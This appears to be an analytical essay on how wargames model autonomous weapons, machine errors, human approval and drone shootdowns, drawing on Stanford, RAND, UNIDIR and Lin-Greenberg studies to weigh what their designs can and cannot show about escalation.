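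Lamparth and colleagues' own results are evidence against a sizeable effect of accuracy. They first published results for 107 players in 21 teams and reported "No Effect" for accuracy, with an asterisk noting a tendency towards an effect that was not significant at the 95% level. A real and sizeable effect should have become clearer with more than twice as many teams. The asterisk was gone when they reported results for 48 teams, so the 27 additional teams presumably showed little of the tendency, or the reverse.

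A large effect of this wording on teams of this kind therefore looks unlikely, but a small or moderate one remains quite possible. Among the other explanations, inadequate figures and disbelief seem more plausible than inattention, given how the cadets behaved and how reluctant Keating's groups were to give up human control. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from different people doing different tasks.

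Researchers could collect better evidence with little extra effort by having each player privately mark an order before the team starts to talk. This would give 214 answers instead of 48 and show whether discussion erased an initial difference. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* already keeps an archive of game designs and data for other researchers to evaluate and replicate. Yet no wargame published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the accuracy comparison with human teams. The cadet experiment varied the description of testing but included no crisis, and "Black Box Warfare" varied the explanations that came with the advice.

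### Reliability built into the combat tables

Organisers can also build reliability into the rules, so that it affects the game whether or not players believe the briefing. In many tabletop wargames, a player who fires at an enemy vehicle rolls dice and looks up the result in a table. Tarraf and colleagues used this method in a tactical experiment at RAND. They ran a baseline game and a game with AI-enabled vehicles, both about company-sized battles between American and Russian forces. Some of the new robotic vehicles were fully autonomous and others had remote operators.

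The rules also covered countermeasures, including jamming, so the opponent's behaviour could change the reliability of the same vehicle. In an invented example, a remotely operated vehicle hits its target on a die roll of four or more, a chance of one in two. Red then brings up a jammer, which cuts the vehicle's radio link on a roll of five or six, and the vehicle loses its shot. The chance of a hit drops to 1/2 × 2/3, or one in three.

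In RAND's games, players found that remotely operated vehicles had clear disadvantages compared with crewed and fully autonomous ones, and that the other side could easily exploit these disadvantages. Dependence on radio links may well have been one of them. Players sent the robotic vehicles ahead as armed scouts and often used them openly as bait. Both sides changed how they used the vehicles as they discussed what the machines could and couldn't do. Players can't learn in this way if they get a one-sentence briefing and then make a single decision.

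The accuracy figure in the Stanford game also stays the same whatever the Chinese do, even if they try to make the system fail. Real militia boats could crowd the sensors, imitate an attack or send out decoys until the system fired at something it shouldn't. A system might score 95% on a quiet test range and 75% against an opponent who had studied it, which would put it in both of the Stanford groups.

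One weakness of RAND's approach is that the designers choose the numbers in the tables. Tarraf and colleagues call the capabilities "postulated" in the 2025 journal version. If the rules make a radio link easy to jam, players will find that remotely operated vehicles are easy to exploit, but that finding is only as reliable as the designers' original estimate. RAND ran only one game of each type, so it could not measure how much any single number affected the results. The games also provide no evidence on escalation, because the players commanded companies and did not advise governments.

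*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulates a political crisis in which language models lead two states and the rules can produce accidents during play. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Accidents affected the aggressor on 34 turns and the other side on 12, which the paper attributes to the aggressor's more frequent nuclear-level actions. Players can therefore lower the risk of an accident by acting more cautiously. In the Stanford game, the misfire occurred even if a team had voted to hold fire at all costs.

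To find out whether reliability itself affects escalation, a designer would have to vary the briefing and the rules separately. In the cable-ship game, the briefing could tell half the teams that Blue's boats raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless approaches, and tell the other half 15%. Within each half, the dice would produce false alarms at 1% in some games and 15% in others. If ten harmless vessels approach during a game and the boats stay on auto-fire, the chance of at least one wrongful sinking is about 10% at the lower rate and 80% at the higher.

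The organisers would have caused most of that difference by choosing the rates. The players would have contributed through whether they used auto-fire, how soon they switched it off and what they ordered after a sinking. Teams that had read a rate of 1% but were playing at 15% would discover the higher rate by sinking fishing boats, and the organisers could count how many boats each team sank before it changed the setting.

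## Rules of engagement and machine errors fixed in advance

In the version of the cable-ship game just described, a team that distrusts its boats can switch auto-fire off. Organisers can remove that choice by issuing the rules of engagement themselves, or by letting players recommend rules and then overruling them. They can also decide before play that a machine will kill someone.

When players choose the rules of engagement, organisers learn how much force people will authorise. But the choice makes later comparisons harder, because cautious teams pick cautious rules and would probably react cautiously to an incident under any rules. If organisers impose the rules instead, they can assign them at random and see how each set affects otherwise similar teams, but they can't learn whether anyone would have chosen those rules.

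Keating retells a 2019 thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy ordered the US Navy to blockade the island. Horowitz imagines Kennedy programming an automated system to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to get through. A wargame organiser could impose this order on the American players to learn what happens when such a system meets an ambiguous ship, or make it optional to learn whether they would accept it. Horowitz gives a reason to expect refusals: militaries in a crisis value "informational awareness and control over decisions" above almost anything else. If he is right, imposing the order starts the game with a decision that few real commanders would make.

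### The seven orders in the Stanford game

The Stanford game lets players recommend the rules in its first move and imposes a rule in its second. These are the seven orders on the menu, with the label that Lamparth and colleagues gave each one when they scored the teams' aggressiveness:

| Order | What it governs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire at all costs | When to fire | De-escalatory |
| Hold fire without the president's approval | On whose authority | De-escalatory |
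| Hold fire unless fired upon | When to fire | De-escalatory |
| A person picks the target and fires | Human control | Aggressive |
| AI picks the target, a person fires | Human control | Aggressive |
| Auto-fire: AI picks the target and fires | Human control | Aggressive |
| Fire at Chinese vessels close to the group, with any weapon the commander thinks fit | When to fire, and at what | Aggressive |

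The menu mixes rules of engagement with degrees of human control, so the combination a team selected matters more than any single choice. "Hold fire unless fired upon" together with auto-fire amounts to automatic return fire. The same rule with a person picking the target and firing is how a cautious navy might operate anyway. A team that selected only auto-fire did not specify what the machine could shoot at. A team that selected both auto-fire and "hold fire without the president's approval" contradicted itself, unless it meant that the president would approve every shot at once, in advance.

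The paper reports the human teams' choices only as differences from those of three OpenAI language models that played the same game, and doesn't count how many teams chose each order. All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did. The two newer models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also chose AI targeting with a person firing more often than people did. In the earlier version of the paper, with 21 human teams, the oldest model also chose auto-fire more often than people did, but the version with 48 teams no longer lists that difference.

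These comparisons suggest some human wariness of the AI system, but such a gap could exist whether 2 human teams chose auto-fire or 20. People also ticked "hold fire unless fired upon" less often, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were more aggressive, since some may have preferred one of the two stricter orders. A count from the posted data would settle both points, and anyone citing the game on how readily officials would delegate force should do it first.

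### The president's override

The players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), contains no warning that the weapon will misfire. After a team submits its recommendation, the organisers start the second move, in which the president has put the weapon on auto-fire whatever the team advised.

Three days and hundreds of incidents later, a destroyer linked to the AI system opens fire on militia vessels near the strike group and causes heavy Chinese casualties. The dead become heroes in China, where people on social media call for the United States to be punished. America's allies stay quiet and wait to see what Washington does. The teams then choose from a new set of options, ranging from diplomacy and economic incentives to cyber operations and invasion.

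The organisers also tell every team that the system did not perform as intended. The scenario text for the second move describes only a destroyer opening fire, and militiamen had already shot at an American helicopter, so without that statement a player could reasonably have thought the system had responded to a real attack. By calling it a malfunction, the organisers made the shooting a clear case of accidental escalation. Real officials would probably spend the first hours, perhaps days, trying to establish whether the system had malfunctioned.

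The teams make their later decisions only after the president has chosen auto-fire and the weapon has killed people. Suppose, using invented figures, that one government in ten would authorise auto-fire in such a crisis, that the weapon would then misfire fatally half the time, and that 40% of governments would order an attack after a misfire. The chance of reaching an attack by this route is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%. The script makes the first two events certain, so attacks would occur in 40% of runs. The Stanford experiment could help estimate only the third figure, the rate of attack after a misfire.

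Even that estimate would lack a comparison, because every team faced the misfire. No team had three quiet days instead, so the experiment can't show how much more aggressive the misfire made the players. It also can't show how much they cared that a machine did the killing, because no team faced the same deaths caused by an overtired human gunner.

The override could also affect the players' response by changing how responsible they feel for the decision. A team that advised auto-fire has its own judgement to defend, so it may find it harder to apologise than a team that advised holding fire. Lamparth and colleagues found that teams with aggressive orders in the first move had a 94% chance of acting aggressively in the second, compared with 65% for teams with de-escalatory orders. The 95% intervals, about 86–100% and 50–78%, don't overlap.

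This result is less alarming than it looks because the labels are broad. In the second move, "aggressive" covers gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo as well as invasion, and only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. The paper describes this classification as subjective. The gap between the two groups probably reflects a real difference in outlook, but players who are more hawkish would produce it as easily as players defending their earlier advice. Organisers could separate these explanations by having the president accept or overrule each team's advice at random.

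### A misfire with a human in the loop

Keating's June 2026 Vox article shows how easily such a script can mislead a careful player. In his autumn 2025 session, the political staffers and China specialists playing advisers to Xi Jinping had all kept a human in the loop.

A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed US soldiers. American politicians demanded retaliation, US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to formally allying with Taiwan and basing troops there.

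The misfire doesn't support Keating's comment that his group's approach was "Not cautious enough, as it turned out." It seems very likely that the organisers wrote the misfire in beforehand, since no recommendation could prevent it in the version with American players, and Keating himself describes his story as coming from the script of a wargame. If they did, a group that refused to switch the system on would have faced the same American deaths.

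It is also unclear how a system that needed a person's order fired. The software may have fired despite its setting, an officer may have approved a shot after a false warning, or the president may have overruled the group, as in the earlier version. A physical lock on the guns would guard against faulty software but not against an officer who trusts a false warning. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official whom Keating interviewed, says meaningful human control requires that a system never exceed the authority it was given. The system in the script seems to violate that condition, and players can't tell what to fix unless they know how that happened.

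The groups' insistence on human approval is decent evidence about what such people will authorise. But no human player had the chance to refuse the fatal shot, so the deaths that followed are not evidence that human approval fails.

### Four ways to introduce an error

A designer can add machine errors to a game by announcing a fixed error rate beforehand, surprising the players with an error as an inject, using a random draw during play, or presenting an incident and letting the players work out its cause. The table gives the probable effects of each method.

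| Method | What players can learn | Precautions | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced rate | The size of the risk, before they choose | Yes, from the start | Towards less escalation |
| Surprise inject | How they react, but nothing about frequency | None that work | Too many incidents; initial orders may be too cautious |
| Random draw | The risk, through experience | Yes, and they can revise them | Depends on the rate; short games often miss rare errors |
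| Ambiguous incident | How they investigate and whom they suspect | Yes, if the game allows logs, pauses or a hotline | Either way, depending on whom they blame |

In the cable-ship game, the announced rate might be one wrongful shot in every 100 approaches by harmless vessels. Blue's cabinet could respond by shrinking the 500-metre zone, posting an officer on the repair ship or warning Red's coast guard. If a boat then sank a trawler, the players would recognise it as an accident and might already have an apology drafted. Real cabinets rarely get such a clear number, so the game probably makes them look better prepared than they would be. It could instead make them look less prepared if the rate sounded so low that players stopped worrying.

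The Stanford game combined an announced figure with an inject, so the figure had no bearing on whether the weapon misfired.

Experienced players in a game about a new AI weapon may well expect a surprise inject in which the weapon goes wrong, since there would be little to discuss otherwise. They then choose safe orders because they expect a trick from the organisers, which real officials don't have to fear. This could explain some of the caution in Keating's session. After the misfire, the same suspicion may make players react more forgivingly or more dramatically than a real government would, because they know the deaths are part of an exercise.

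When a random draw determines whether an error occurs, as in the simulations in *AI Arms and Influence*, players can affect how often errors happen. A Blue team that halves the number of vessels approaching its boats roughly halves its chance of a wrongful shot. This is the fairest method for studying precautions. But organisers still choose the rate, and at one wrongful shot per 100 approaches, most runs of a short game would contain no error. Players who saw no errors in two such runs might conclude that the boats were safe.

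The ambiguous incident is the most realistic. A trawler sinks, one Blue boat's log records a single shot, and Red calls the sinking murder. The players don't know whether the boat got the range wrong, a Red hacker took it over, an officer pressed the wrong button or the trawler opened fire. They may retaliate for a hack that never happened, or blame their own software and apologise for a justified killing.

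A real case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran, was partly similar. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but the report was false and was produced with the help of AI. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to an analyst who misidentified the cargo. Even in hindsight, then, it is hard to divide the blame between the analyst and the software, and the whole account depends on four anonymous sources.

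No weapon malfunctioned in this case, and people could still stop the operation. A game in which every machine error is a misfire leaves out errors like this one, where the machine contributes to a false belief and officers act on it in good faith. It also leaves out the hours in which someone could reconsider. An organiser could easily add such an error to the cable-ship game by giving Blue's cabinet a false report that the trawler is carrying mines.

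### One false alarm under return-fire orders

Preset rules can turn a single error into a battle even if every machine works correctly afterwards. Suppose Red has sent six armed, uncrewed boats to face Blue's six. Both sides have ordered their boats to return fire automatically, one shot for each shot received. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every shot sinks one boat and that another boat from the side that was hit fires back two seconds later.

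At the start, a Blue boat mistakes a burst of radar noise for gunfire. It fires and sinks a Red boat. Two seconds later another Red boat, which has detected a real shot, sinks a Blue boat. Blue's next boat has then detected a real shot too, so it fires, and the exchange continues. After 20 seconds and 11 shots, Red has no boats left and Blue has one.

Only the first shot was a mistake. The other ten complied with orders that both governments probably considered defensive, and better sensors would not have prevented any of them once the first boat had sunk. Neither order included a condition for stopping, so the exchange ended only when Red ran out of boats. Keating mentions a financial parallel from Paul Scharre's *Army of None*. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to each other so fast that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes. The index recovered within the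 hour, but the loss of the boats was permanent.

When an officer on Red's side must approve each of Red's shots, Blue's first shot still sinks a Red boat, but Red needs permission to return fire. If the officer refuses, Blue's boats detect no more fire and the incident ends with one boat lost. Each approval leads to the loss of two more boats, because Red's shot sinks a Blue boat and Blue's automatic reply sinks another Red boat. When the officer is on Blue's side instead, the shot triggered by the false alarm needs approval, so a refusal means that nobody fires.

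The table shows the average number of boats lost if each officer approves 50% of requests and if each approves 90%, assuming all decisions are independent.

| Who needs human approval | Boats lost, 50% approval | Boats lost, 90% approval | Chance that nobody fires, 50% approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| Red only | 2.9 | 8.4 | 0% |
| Blue only | 2.0 | 7.9 | 50% |
| Both sides | 1.0 | 6.2 | 50% |

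Requiring human approval helps in every row, and it helps most on the side with the false alarm, though nobody knows in advance which side that will be. The benefit depends on how often the officers approve. Officers who have just watched a boat explode may approve nearly everything, and then even requiring approval on both sides saves fewer than half of the 11 boats. An organiser who wrote the officers' decisions into the rules would therefore largely determine the result. If players made the decisions, their approval rate would be the game's most interesting finding.

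The example also favours human approval because its only alarm is false. If Blue attacked deliberately and fired every two seconds, it would sink all six Red boats within ten seconds. A Red officer who needed a minute to decide would lose all the boats before firing, whereas boats on automatic return fire would at least shoot back. Players' choice of rules reveals little unless they face both false alarms and real attacks without knowing which is coming, because human approval appears to have no drawbacks when every alarm is false, and automatic fire appears essential when every attack is real.

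### Whether organisers should script the error

The best argument for scripting an error is that serious errors are rare. If a fatal misfire occurred by chance in one game out of 50, organisers running 48 games could expect about one, and would have a 38% chance of seeing none. Watching 48 teams respond to a misfire would take about 2,400 games and, with teams the size of Stanford's, more than 10,000 players, which is impractical. A commentary in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about nuclear strategy, where researchers turn to games because they have no nuclear wars between states to observe. Rautenbach likewise recommends games for problems that are complex but seldom arise.

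A script also gives every team the same problem. Players, adjudicators and the structure of the game all introduce differences that are very hard to control, as War on the Rocks notes. If one team's boats sank a trawler with two people aboard and another's sank a ferry with 200, nobody could sensibly compare the teams' responses.

The main objection to scripting a machine error is that it overrides the players' safeguards. Governments can choose cautious rules, keep ships apart, agree on signals or leave the weapon switched off, and these measures mostly serve to prevent accidents. In a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution, experts discussed safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels operating near Chinese ones. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refuses to,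 or agrees and then cheats (Breaking Defense, 2024). This was the participants' judgement, and nobody measured whether the rules prevented accidents. But a scripted collision would have made the rules look useless, because it would have happened whichever rules the players chose.

Scripting a misfire also changes who has to respond to it. Outside a game, governments that avoid auto-fire would seldom face such a misfire, while bolder governments would face it more often. The Stanford organisers gave the misfire to every team. If bolder teams also react more aggressively, as the 94% and 65% figures tentatively suggest, the average response in the game is milder than that of the governments most likely to have such an accident. The script can therefore overstate how often a crisis reaches this point, while understating how violent it becomes afterwards.

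On balance, scripting errors is justified for studying how teams respond to them, but it is a poor way to study whether autonomous weapons are safe to deploy. Organisers can soften the objection by letting each team's orders decide what form the error takes. In the cable-ship game, a boat on auto-fire would sink the trawler. A boat with a human in the loop would wrongly label the trawler an attacker, and a player would have 30 seconds to approve or refuse the shot. A boat with locked guns would fail to recognise a real attack. All the teams would then have to deal with a machine's mistake, and their precautions would still affect what happened. However, they would no longer face identical situations, so the organisers would need more games to compare them.

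An easier change would be to keep the Stanford script but randomly assign half the teams to face the misfire and the other half to face three tense days without one. Comparing the two groups would show how much escalation the misfire added.

### Stating the assumptions openly

Whatever method organisers choose, they should describe it where readers will find it. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) did this well for six exercises on human control of autonomous weapons that it held between September 2020 and June 2021 with 198 experts from 75 countries. The summary, *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021), has a section headed "Scope and Assumptions".

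The experts considered five steps of an attack: finding the target, tracking it, making final checks, engaging, and assessing the result. For each step they picked the most suitable of four levels of control, from direct operation by a person to full autonomy without supervision. They made these choices once in general terms and then for four scenarios, which differed in whether the target moved, whether people were inside it, whether its location was known, and how much danger civilians were in. The exercise was closer to a structured discussion than to a wargame, since the experts rated options but did not have to deal with the consequences of their choices.

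UNIDIR set all four scenarios on land, in a war already under way between two states, and assumed that technology would improve gradually over the next five to ten years. It left out cyber weapons, surveillance systems, AI that helps commanders plan, and decisions to develop, test or buy a weapon. After a pilot exercise, it also dropped the earlier stages of decision-making, including the writing of rules of engagement, to leave more time for the attack. Persi Paoli and colleagues write that the scenarios do not represent all tactical situations and that arguments from one context don't transfer to another.

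This list lets a reader quickly see that the exercises have little bearing on whether autonomous weapons would start a war, because the experts were given a war already under way and rules of engagement written by someone else. The list would be more useful if it also covered errors, such as how often the experts should expect a system to pick the wrong target.

Lamparth and colleagues also disclose their assumptions, but readers have to collect them from the methods section, a figure caption and an appendix. They could prevent most misreadings by stating in one sentence, next to the results, that the misfire happens whatever a team recommends.

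## Which side has autonomous systems

When a briefing gives Blue "autonomous boats", software decides when to fire and nobody is aboard, but a scenario can include either condition without the other. An officer on the repair ship could steer uncrewed boats and fire their guns by radio, leaving every decision to a person. A destroyer with 300 sailors could have its missile defences set to fire automatically, as the American and Japanese warships did in RAND's 2020 game. Organisers also have to decide what each side knows about the other. A Red captain who thinks a Blue officer is watching through the boat's camera may come closer than one who thinks only software is watching.

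Writers often merge the assumption that weapons are autonomous with the assumption that they are uncrewed. Sacks, for example, argues that autonomous weapons lower the political barriers to escalation because fewer of a country's own people risk death. But that effect comes from having no crew aboard, so remotely piloted drones have it too.

On knowledge, Sacks is more careful. He imagines a naval blockade in which the defender's uncrewed vessels fire on any foreign vessel that comes too close, while the attacker approaches in crewed ships. He names four cases:

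| | The defender has made the threat clear | The defender has not |
|---|---|---|
| The vessels behave predictably | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| They don't | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable because neither side has to guess. His conclusion rests on argument, and some of his cases would be hard to tell apart in a game. Players commanding the approaching ships have the same information in tripwire deterrence and in a tripwire bluff, so they should make the same choice in both. If every team turns back, the organisers learn that players believed the threat, but not whether the blockade works. CSIS ran a trial in 2023 that varied what players knew about a rival's AI, and concluded that the balance of AI capabilities probably doesn't change how risky a crisis seems.

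### Mixes of people and machines

RAND suggests that how two sides escalate could depend on whether people or machines make most of each side's decisions, and on which of them make up most of its forces on the battlefield. According to Fukuda's article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND expects the least escalation, and the least harmful miscalculations, when people decide and machines fight. A person can stop an order that makes no sense, and a government has less reason to retaliate when it loses a vehicle with no one in it.

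Escalation should be most dangerous when machines make the decisions and people crew the forces. Events can move too fast for people to intervene, and each loss brings deaths that create pressure to retaliate. A country could end up with this combination if it bought decision software before it replaced its crewed ships.

The remaining combinations are harder to rank. When people decide for crewed forces, as in most past wars, there should be fewer surprises, but losses are painful. Having machines decide for uncrewed forces would bring more surprises but less painful losses. Which is worse depends on the size of these two differences, which can't be determined from this argument alone.

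If Blue's software fires by mistake, whether anyone dies depends on whether the Red target is crewed, while the crewing of Blue's own forces matters when Red fires. A side can therefore adopt the mix that RAND favours and still kill people. In the game, Japan and the United States had that mix but caused the first deaths. Until then, China had destroyed only uncrewed targets.

Fukuda reports RAND's conclusion that the safer mix also left Japan and the United States passive, while China chose when to escalate. Crews can deter an attack because killing them would create pressure to retaliate, so a force that nobody would avenge is a poor deterrent. Sacks cites the political scientist Glenn Snyder's image of deployed troops as a "plate-glass window" that an aggressor must break, and gives the American brigade sent to West Berlin in 1961 as an example.

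The game illustrates all this but does not test it, partly because the two sides differed in more than their mixes. China had AI decision-making, crewed forces and the aim of dominating the region. If China escalated more, any of the three could be the reason. At a minimum, a test would have other teams play with the mixes swapped, so that China relied on human decisions and uncrewed forces, and its opponents on AI and crewed forces. If China still drove the escalation, its goals would be the more likely cause. Separating the effect of machine decisions from that of crews would also require games with the two remaining mixes, AI with uncrewed forces and human decisions with crewed forces.

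### Losing a drone or a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, isolated one of these factors, whether anyone was aboard. *Game of Drones* (2019) reports the games he ran at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing the same planning cell at a US air operations centre. The teams had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond. They wrote their own plans instead of choosing from a list of options.

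The scenario involves a border dispute between two invented countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed US reconnaissance plane in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage lands in Katunia. Four teams read that the plane was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four had died.

None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three other teams did. According to Lin-Greenberg, one drone team moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted a condemnation at the United Nations, fighter escorts for future drones, and a threat of sanctions if Katunia kept its missiles near the border. Of the remaining two, one chose a diplomatic protest with a higher alert level, and the other chose a show of force.

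Two of the teams that lost a crew planned strikes on Katunian military facilities, and two sent troops into Katunia to bring back the bodies.

With only seven teams, luck is a plausible explanation for the result. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams would have ordered strikes anyway, the chance that those three were the teams with a dead crew would be 1 in 35, or about 3%, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven. But one of the three strikes is doubtful. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), that team held off on punishing Katunia and planned to attack only forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. Without that strike, the chance that all the strikes came from teams with a dead crew rises to 1 in 7. One drone team also agreed to destroy the missile site, then backed down.

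The planes also differed in price, at about $17 million for the Liberty and $4 million for the Predator. The difference probably mattered little, because the teams that lost the Liberty talked about the crew and never mentioned the money.

Lin-Greenberg calls the sample of wargames too small for statistical inference and supplements it with a survey experiment on 158 US military officers. The officers read about a similar shootdown and picked one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot survived.

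The dissertation breaks down the answers for a smaller sample of 78 officers, with about 20 in each group:

| What the rival shot down | Chose an airstrike | Chose an airstrike or a show of force |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 21% | 37% |
| Crewed plane, pilot rescued | 32% | 53% |
| Crewed plane, pilot captured | 26% | 68% |
| Crewed plane, pilot killed | 57% | 81% |

The pilot's death accounts for most of the difference in airstrikes. When the pilot was rescued, six of 19 officers chose an airstrike, only two more than after the loss of a drone.

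A survey of 1,609 members of the American public provides firmer evidence on milder responses. On a scale from 1 (no action) to 5 (airstrike), the average response to a strong rival was 2.50 when it attacked a drone, 3.18 when it attacked a pilot who was rescued, and 3.48 when the pilot died. About 70% of the gap between the drone and the dead pilot was present even when the pilot was rescued. People seem to object to an attack on a person whether or not it kills them.

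### Why a lost drone provokes less

Lin-Greenberg calls the effect remote-controlled restraint and proposes two causes. First, planners retaliate to prevent further harm, so if the harm was slight they see little need to weaken the rival, especially when a strike could provoke a bigger response. Second, anger makes people want revenge and accept more risk to get it, so they show more restraint when they are less angry.

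The discussions fit the practical explanation best. Every team that lost a crew talked about reducing Katunia's ability to attack again, and no team that lost a drone did. One team that lost a drone agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Some players were also angry, including an army colonel who said "The gloves are off", while players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill.

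The groups differed less clearly in their concern about looking weak. Drone teams also feared that doing nothing would invite another attack, and this fear was stronger than Lin-Greenberg had expected. He adds that a country may become less restrained if it keeps losing drones, and sooner if it has few of them.

Two real incidents look similar. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is imperfect because the jet was Russia's second loss in two months, and Russia's patience may have been running out.

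Both the Predator and the Liberty had human pilots, though the Predator's sat on the ground. No team handed a decision to a machine, and no machine made a mistake. The results therefore concern lost crews and provide very little evidence about auto-fire. Lin-Greenberg treats the matter as open, asking in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025) what happens "when more drones are more autonomous". A designer could test this by varying the missile battery as well as the plane. Half the teams would learn that a Katunian officer gave the order to fire, and half that the battery was on auto-fire. If players forgive a machine's shot more readily than an officer's, machine decisions might calm a crisis in this one respect. But players might equally find it intolerable that nobody in Katunia had made the decision.

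### More shootdowns, milder responses

A rival who expects no retaliation for shooting down a drone has less reason to hold fire. Lin-Greenberg tested this with the same seven teams in another scenario, which he reports in the dissertation. A Katunian attack aircraft has entered Dakastan's airspace, isn't answering the radio and is 30 minutes from a base used by American forces. Three teams faced a crewed Su-25 jet and four faced a CH-4 drone.

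The teams facing the jet looked for innocent explanations, such as the pilot being lost, defecting or having a broken radio. All three teams sent fighters to intercept it. Two planned warning shots, and one would have escorted it indefinitely unless it posed a direct threat. The teams facing the drone were quicker to assume an attack and mostly skipped the intermediate steps. One went straight to putting its air defences on alert, with orders to shoot if the drone approached a town or a base. The difference was partly practical because, as a fighter pilot pointed out, warning shots have little effect when nobody is in the aircraft.

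Lin-Greenberg gave the 78 officers a similar choice. Of those facing a drone, 51.3% would shoot it down, compared with 10.3% of those facing a crewed jet. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36.2% and 9.3%.

Multiplying the officers' answers to the two surveys gives a rough idea of the combined effect:

| | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Defender shoots it down | 51.3% | 10.3% |
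| Owner responds with an airstrike | 21.1% | 57.1% |
| Both happen | 10.8% | 5.9% |

For every 100 intrusions, drones would lead to about 11 airstrikes and crewed aircraft to about 6, because the defender is five times more likely to shoot down a drone, although its owner is 2.7 times less likely to respond to a shootdown with a strike. The crewed figures assume that the pilot always dies, so they probably overstate the danger of crewed flights. Based on the public's answers, the rates are nearly equal, at about 2–4 airstrikes per 100 intrusions for drones and 2–3 for crewed aircraft.

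These sums are weak evidence, because the groups were small and the two surveys describe different events (an armed aircraft in friendly airspace and a spy plane over international waters). Americans also answered for both sides, and a Russian or Chinese officer might choose differently. But the sums do show that a game that begins once the aircraft is down captures only the middle row, in which drones look far safer.

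Drones may also fly more often. In another game, Lin-Greenberg asked the teams to send a Predator, a Liberty or both to photograph a suspected training camp across the border. Six of the seven sent only the drone, and the other sent both. The teams couldn't refuse the mission, so the game doesn't show that drones lead to more missions. In his surveys, however, officers were more willing to start an operation if they could use drones. If the number of flights doubled, so would the expected number of airstrikes.

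Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to grow into a wider war. Lucas Schleusener, discussing the book, quotes its phrase "more but milder conflicts" and notes that leaders often see shooting down a drone as a low-risk way to show displeasure. Events in 2025 fit this pattern. MIT News recounts that NATO countries typically tried to shoot down the drones that Russia flew into their territory, but when three Russian jets entered Estonian airspace in September, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down. The evidence that individual incidents are milder seems strong. The total number of serious crises also depends on how much the number of incidents grows, which the wargames didn't measure.

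Players may show restraint after losing a drone even if autonomy causes escalation, because the two effects involve different victims. If Red sinks an uncrewed Blue boat, Blue may not retaliate. If the boat kills two sailors on a Red cutter, Red has to respond to two deaths, and the fact that the boat had no crew hardly eases the pressure. The misfire in the Stanford game is a case of the second kind. Blue's restraint can also make such deaths more likely. If Red learns that Blue never retaliates for its boats, Red's cutters may harass them more often and more closely, and each approach gives a boat set to fire automatically another chance to kill someone.

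### Neither side, one side or both

To find out how much it matters which side has autonomy, organisers would need to run four versions of one scenario: neither side has it, only Blue does, only Red does, or both do. The published games cover some of these versions more than others, and the coverage differs between machine decisions and uncrewed forces.

| Who has it | Machine decisions | Uncrewed forces |
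|---|---|---|
| Neither side | Lin-Greenberg, all games | Lin-Greenberg, teams with crewed aircraft |
| The players' side only | Lamparth and colleagues | Lin-Greenberg, teams that lost a drone |
| The opponent only | No game discussed here | Lin-Greenberg, teams facing an intruding drone |
| Both sides | RAND | RAND; CNAS; CNAS and Hoover |

Lin-Greenberg's games come closest to covering every case, but they differ in more than which side has autonomous systems. In the shootdown game the Americans have lost an aircraft, while in the intruder game they may be about to destroy one, so the results can't be compared directly.

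The column for machine decisions has no controlled comparison. Lamparth and colleagues gave the AI system to the American side in every game. In the 2025 session in which Keating played, China had a system, but the players also switched to China's side, so they were still judging their own side's system.

Games with drones on several sides go back at least to October 2015, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) held a two-day game set in a world where drones had spread widely. Its report on the game, *Game of Drones*, has the same title as Lin-Greenberg's article. CNAS's later game with the Hoover Institution is also of this type. According to Breaking Defense, a CNAS scholar argues that existing rules for avoiding collisions are inadequate or don't apply to uncrewed craft. A game of this type therefore has to assume some rules for how two uncrewed vessels pass each other, and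 those rules may determine whether an incident occurs.

The closest recent examples are the 2026 games described by League and Dawson and in *AI Arms and Influence*, in which software acts as the government. A human cabinet faces a different problem when its own boats and its opponent's all fire automatically, because the boats can exchange fire before the cabinet can intervene, and it then has to deal with the consequences.

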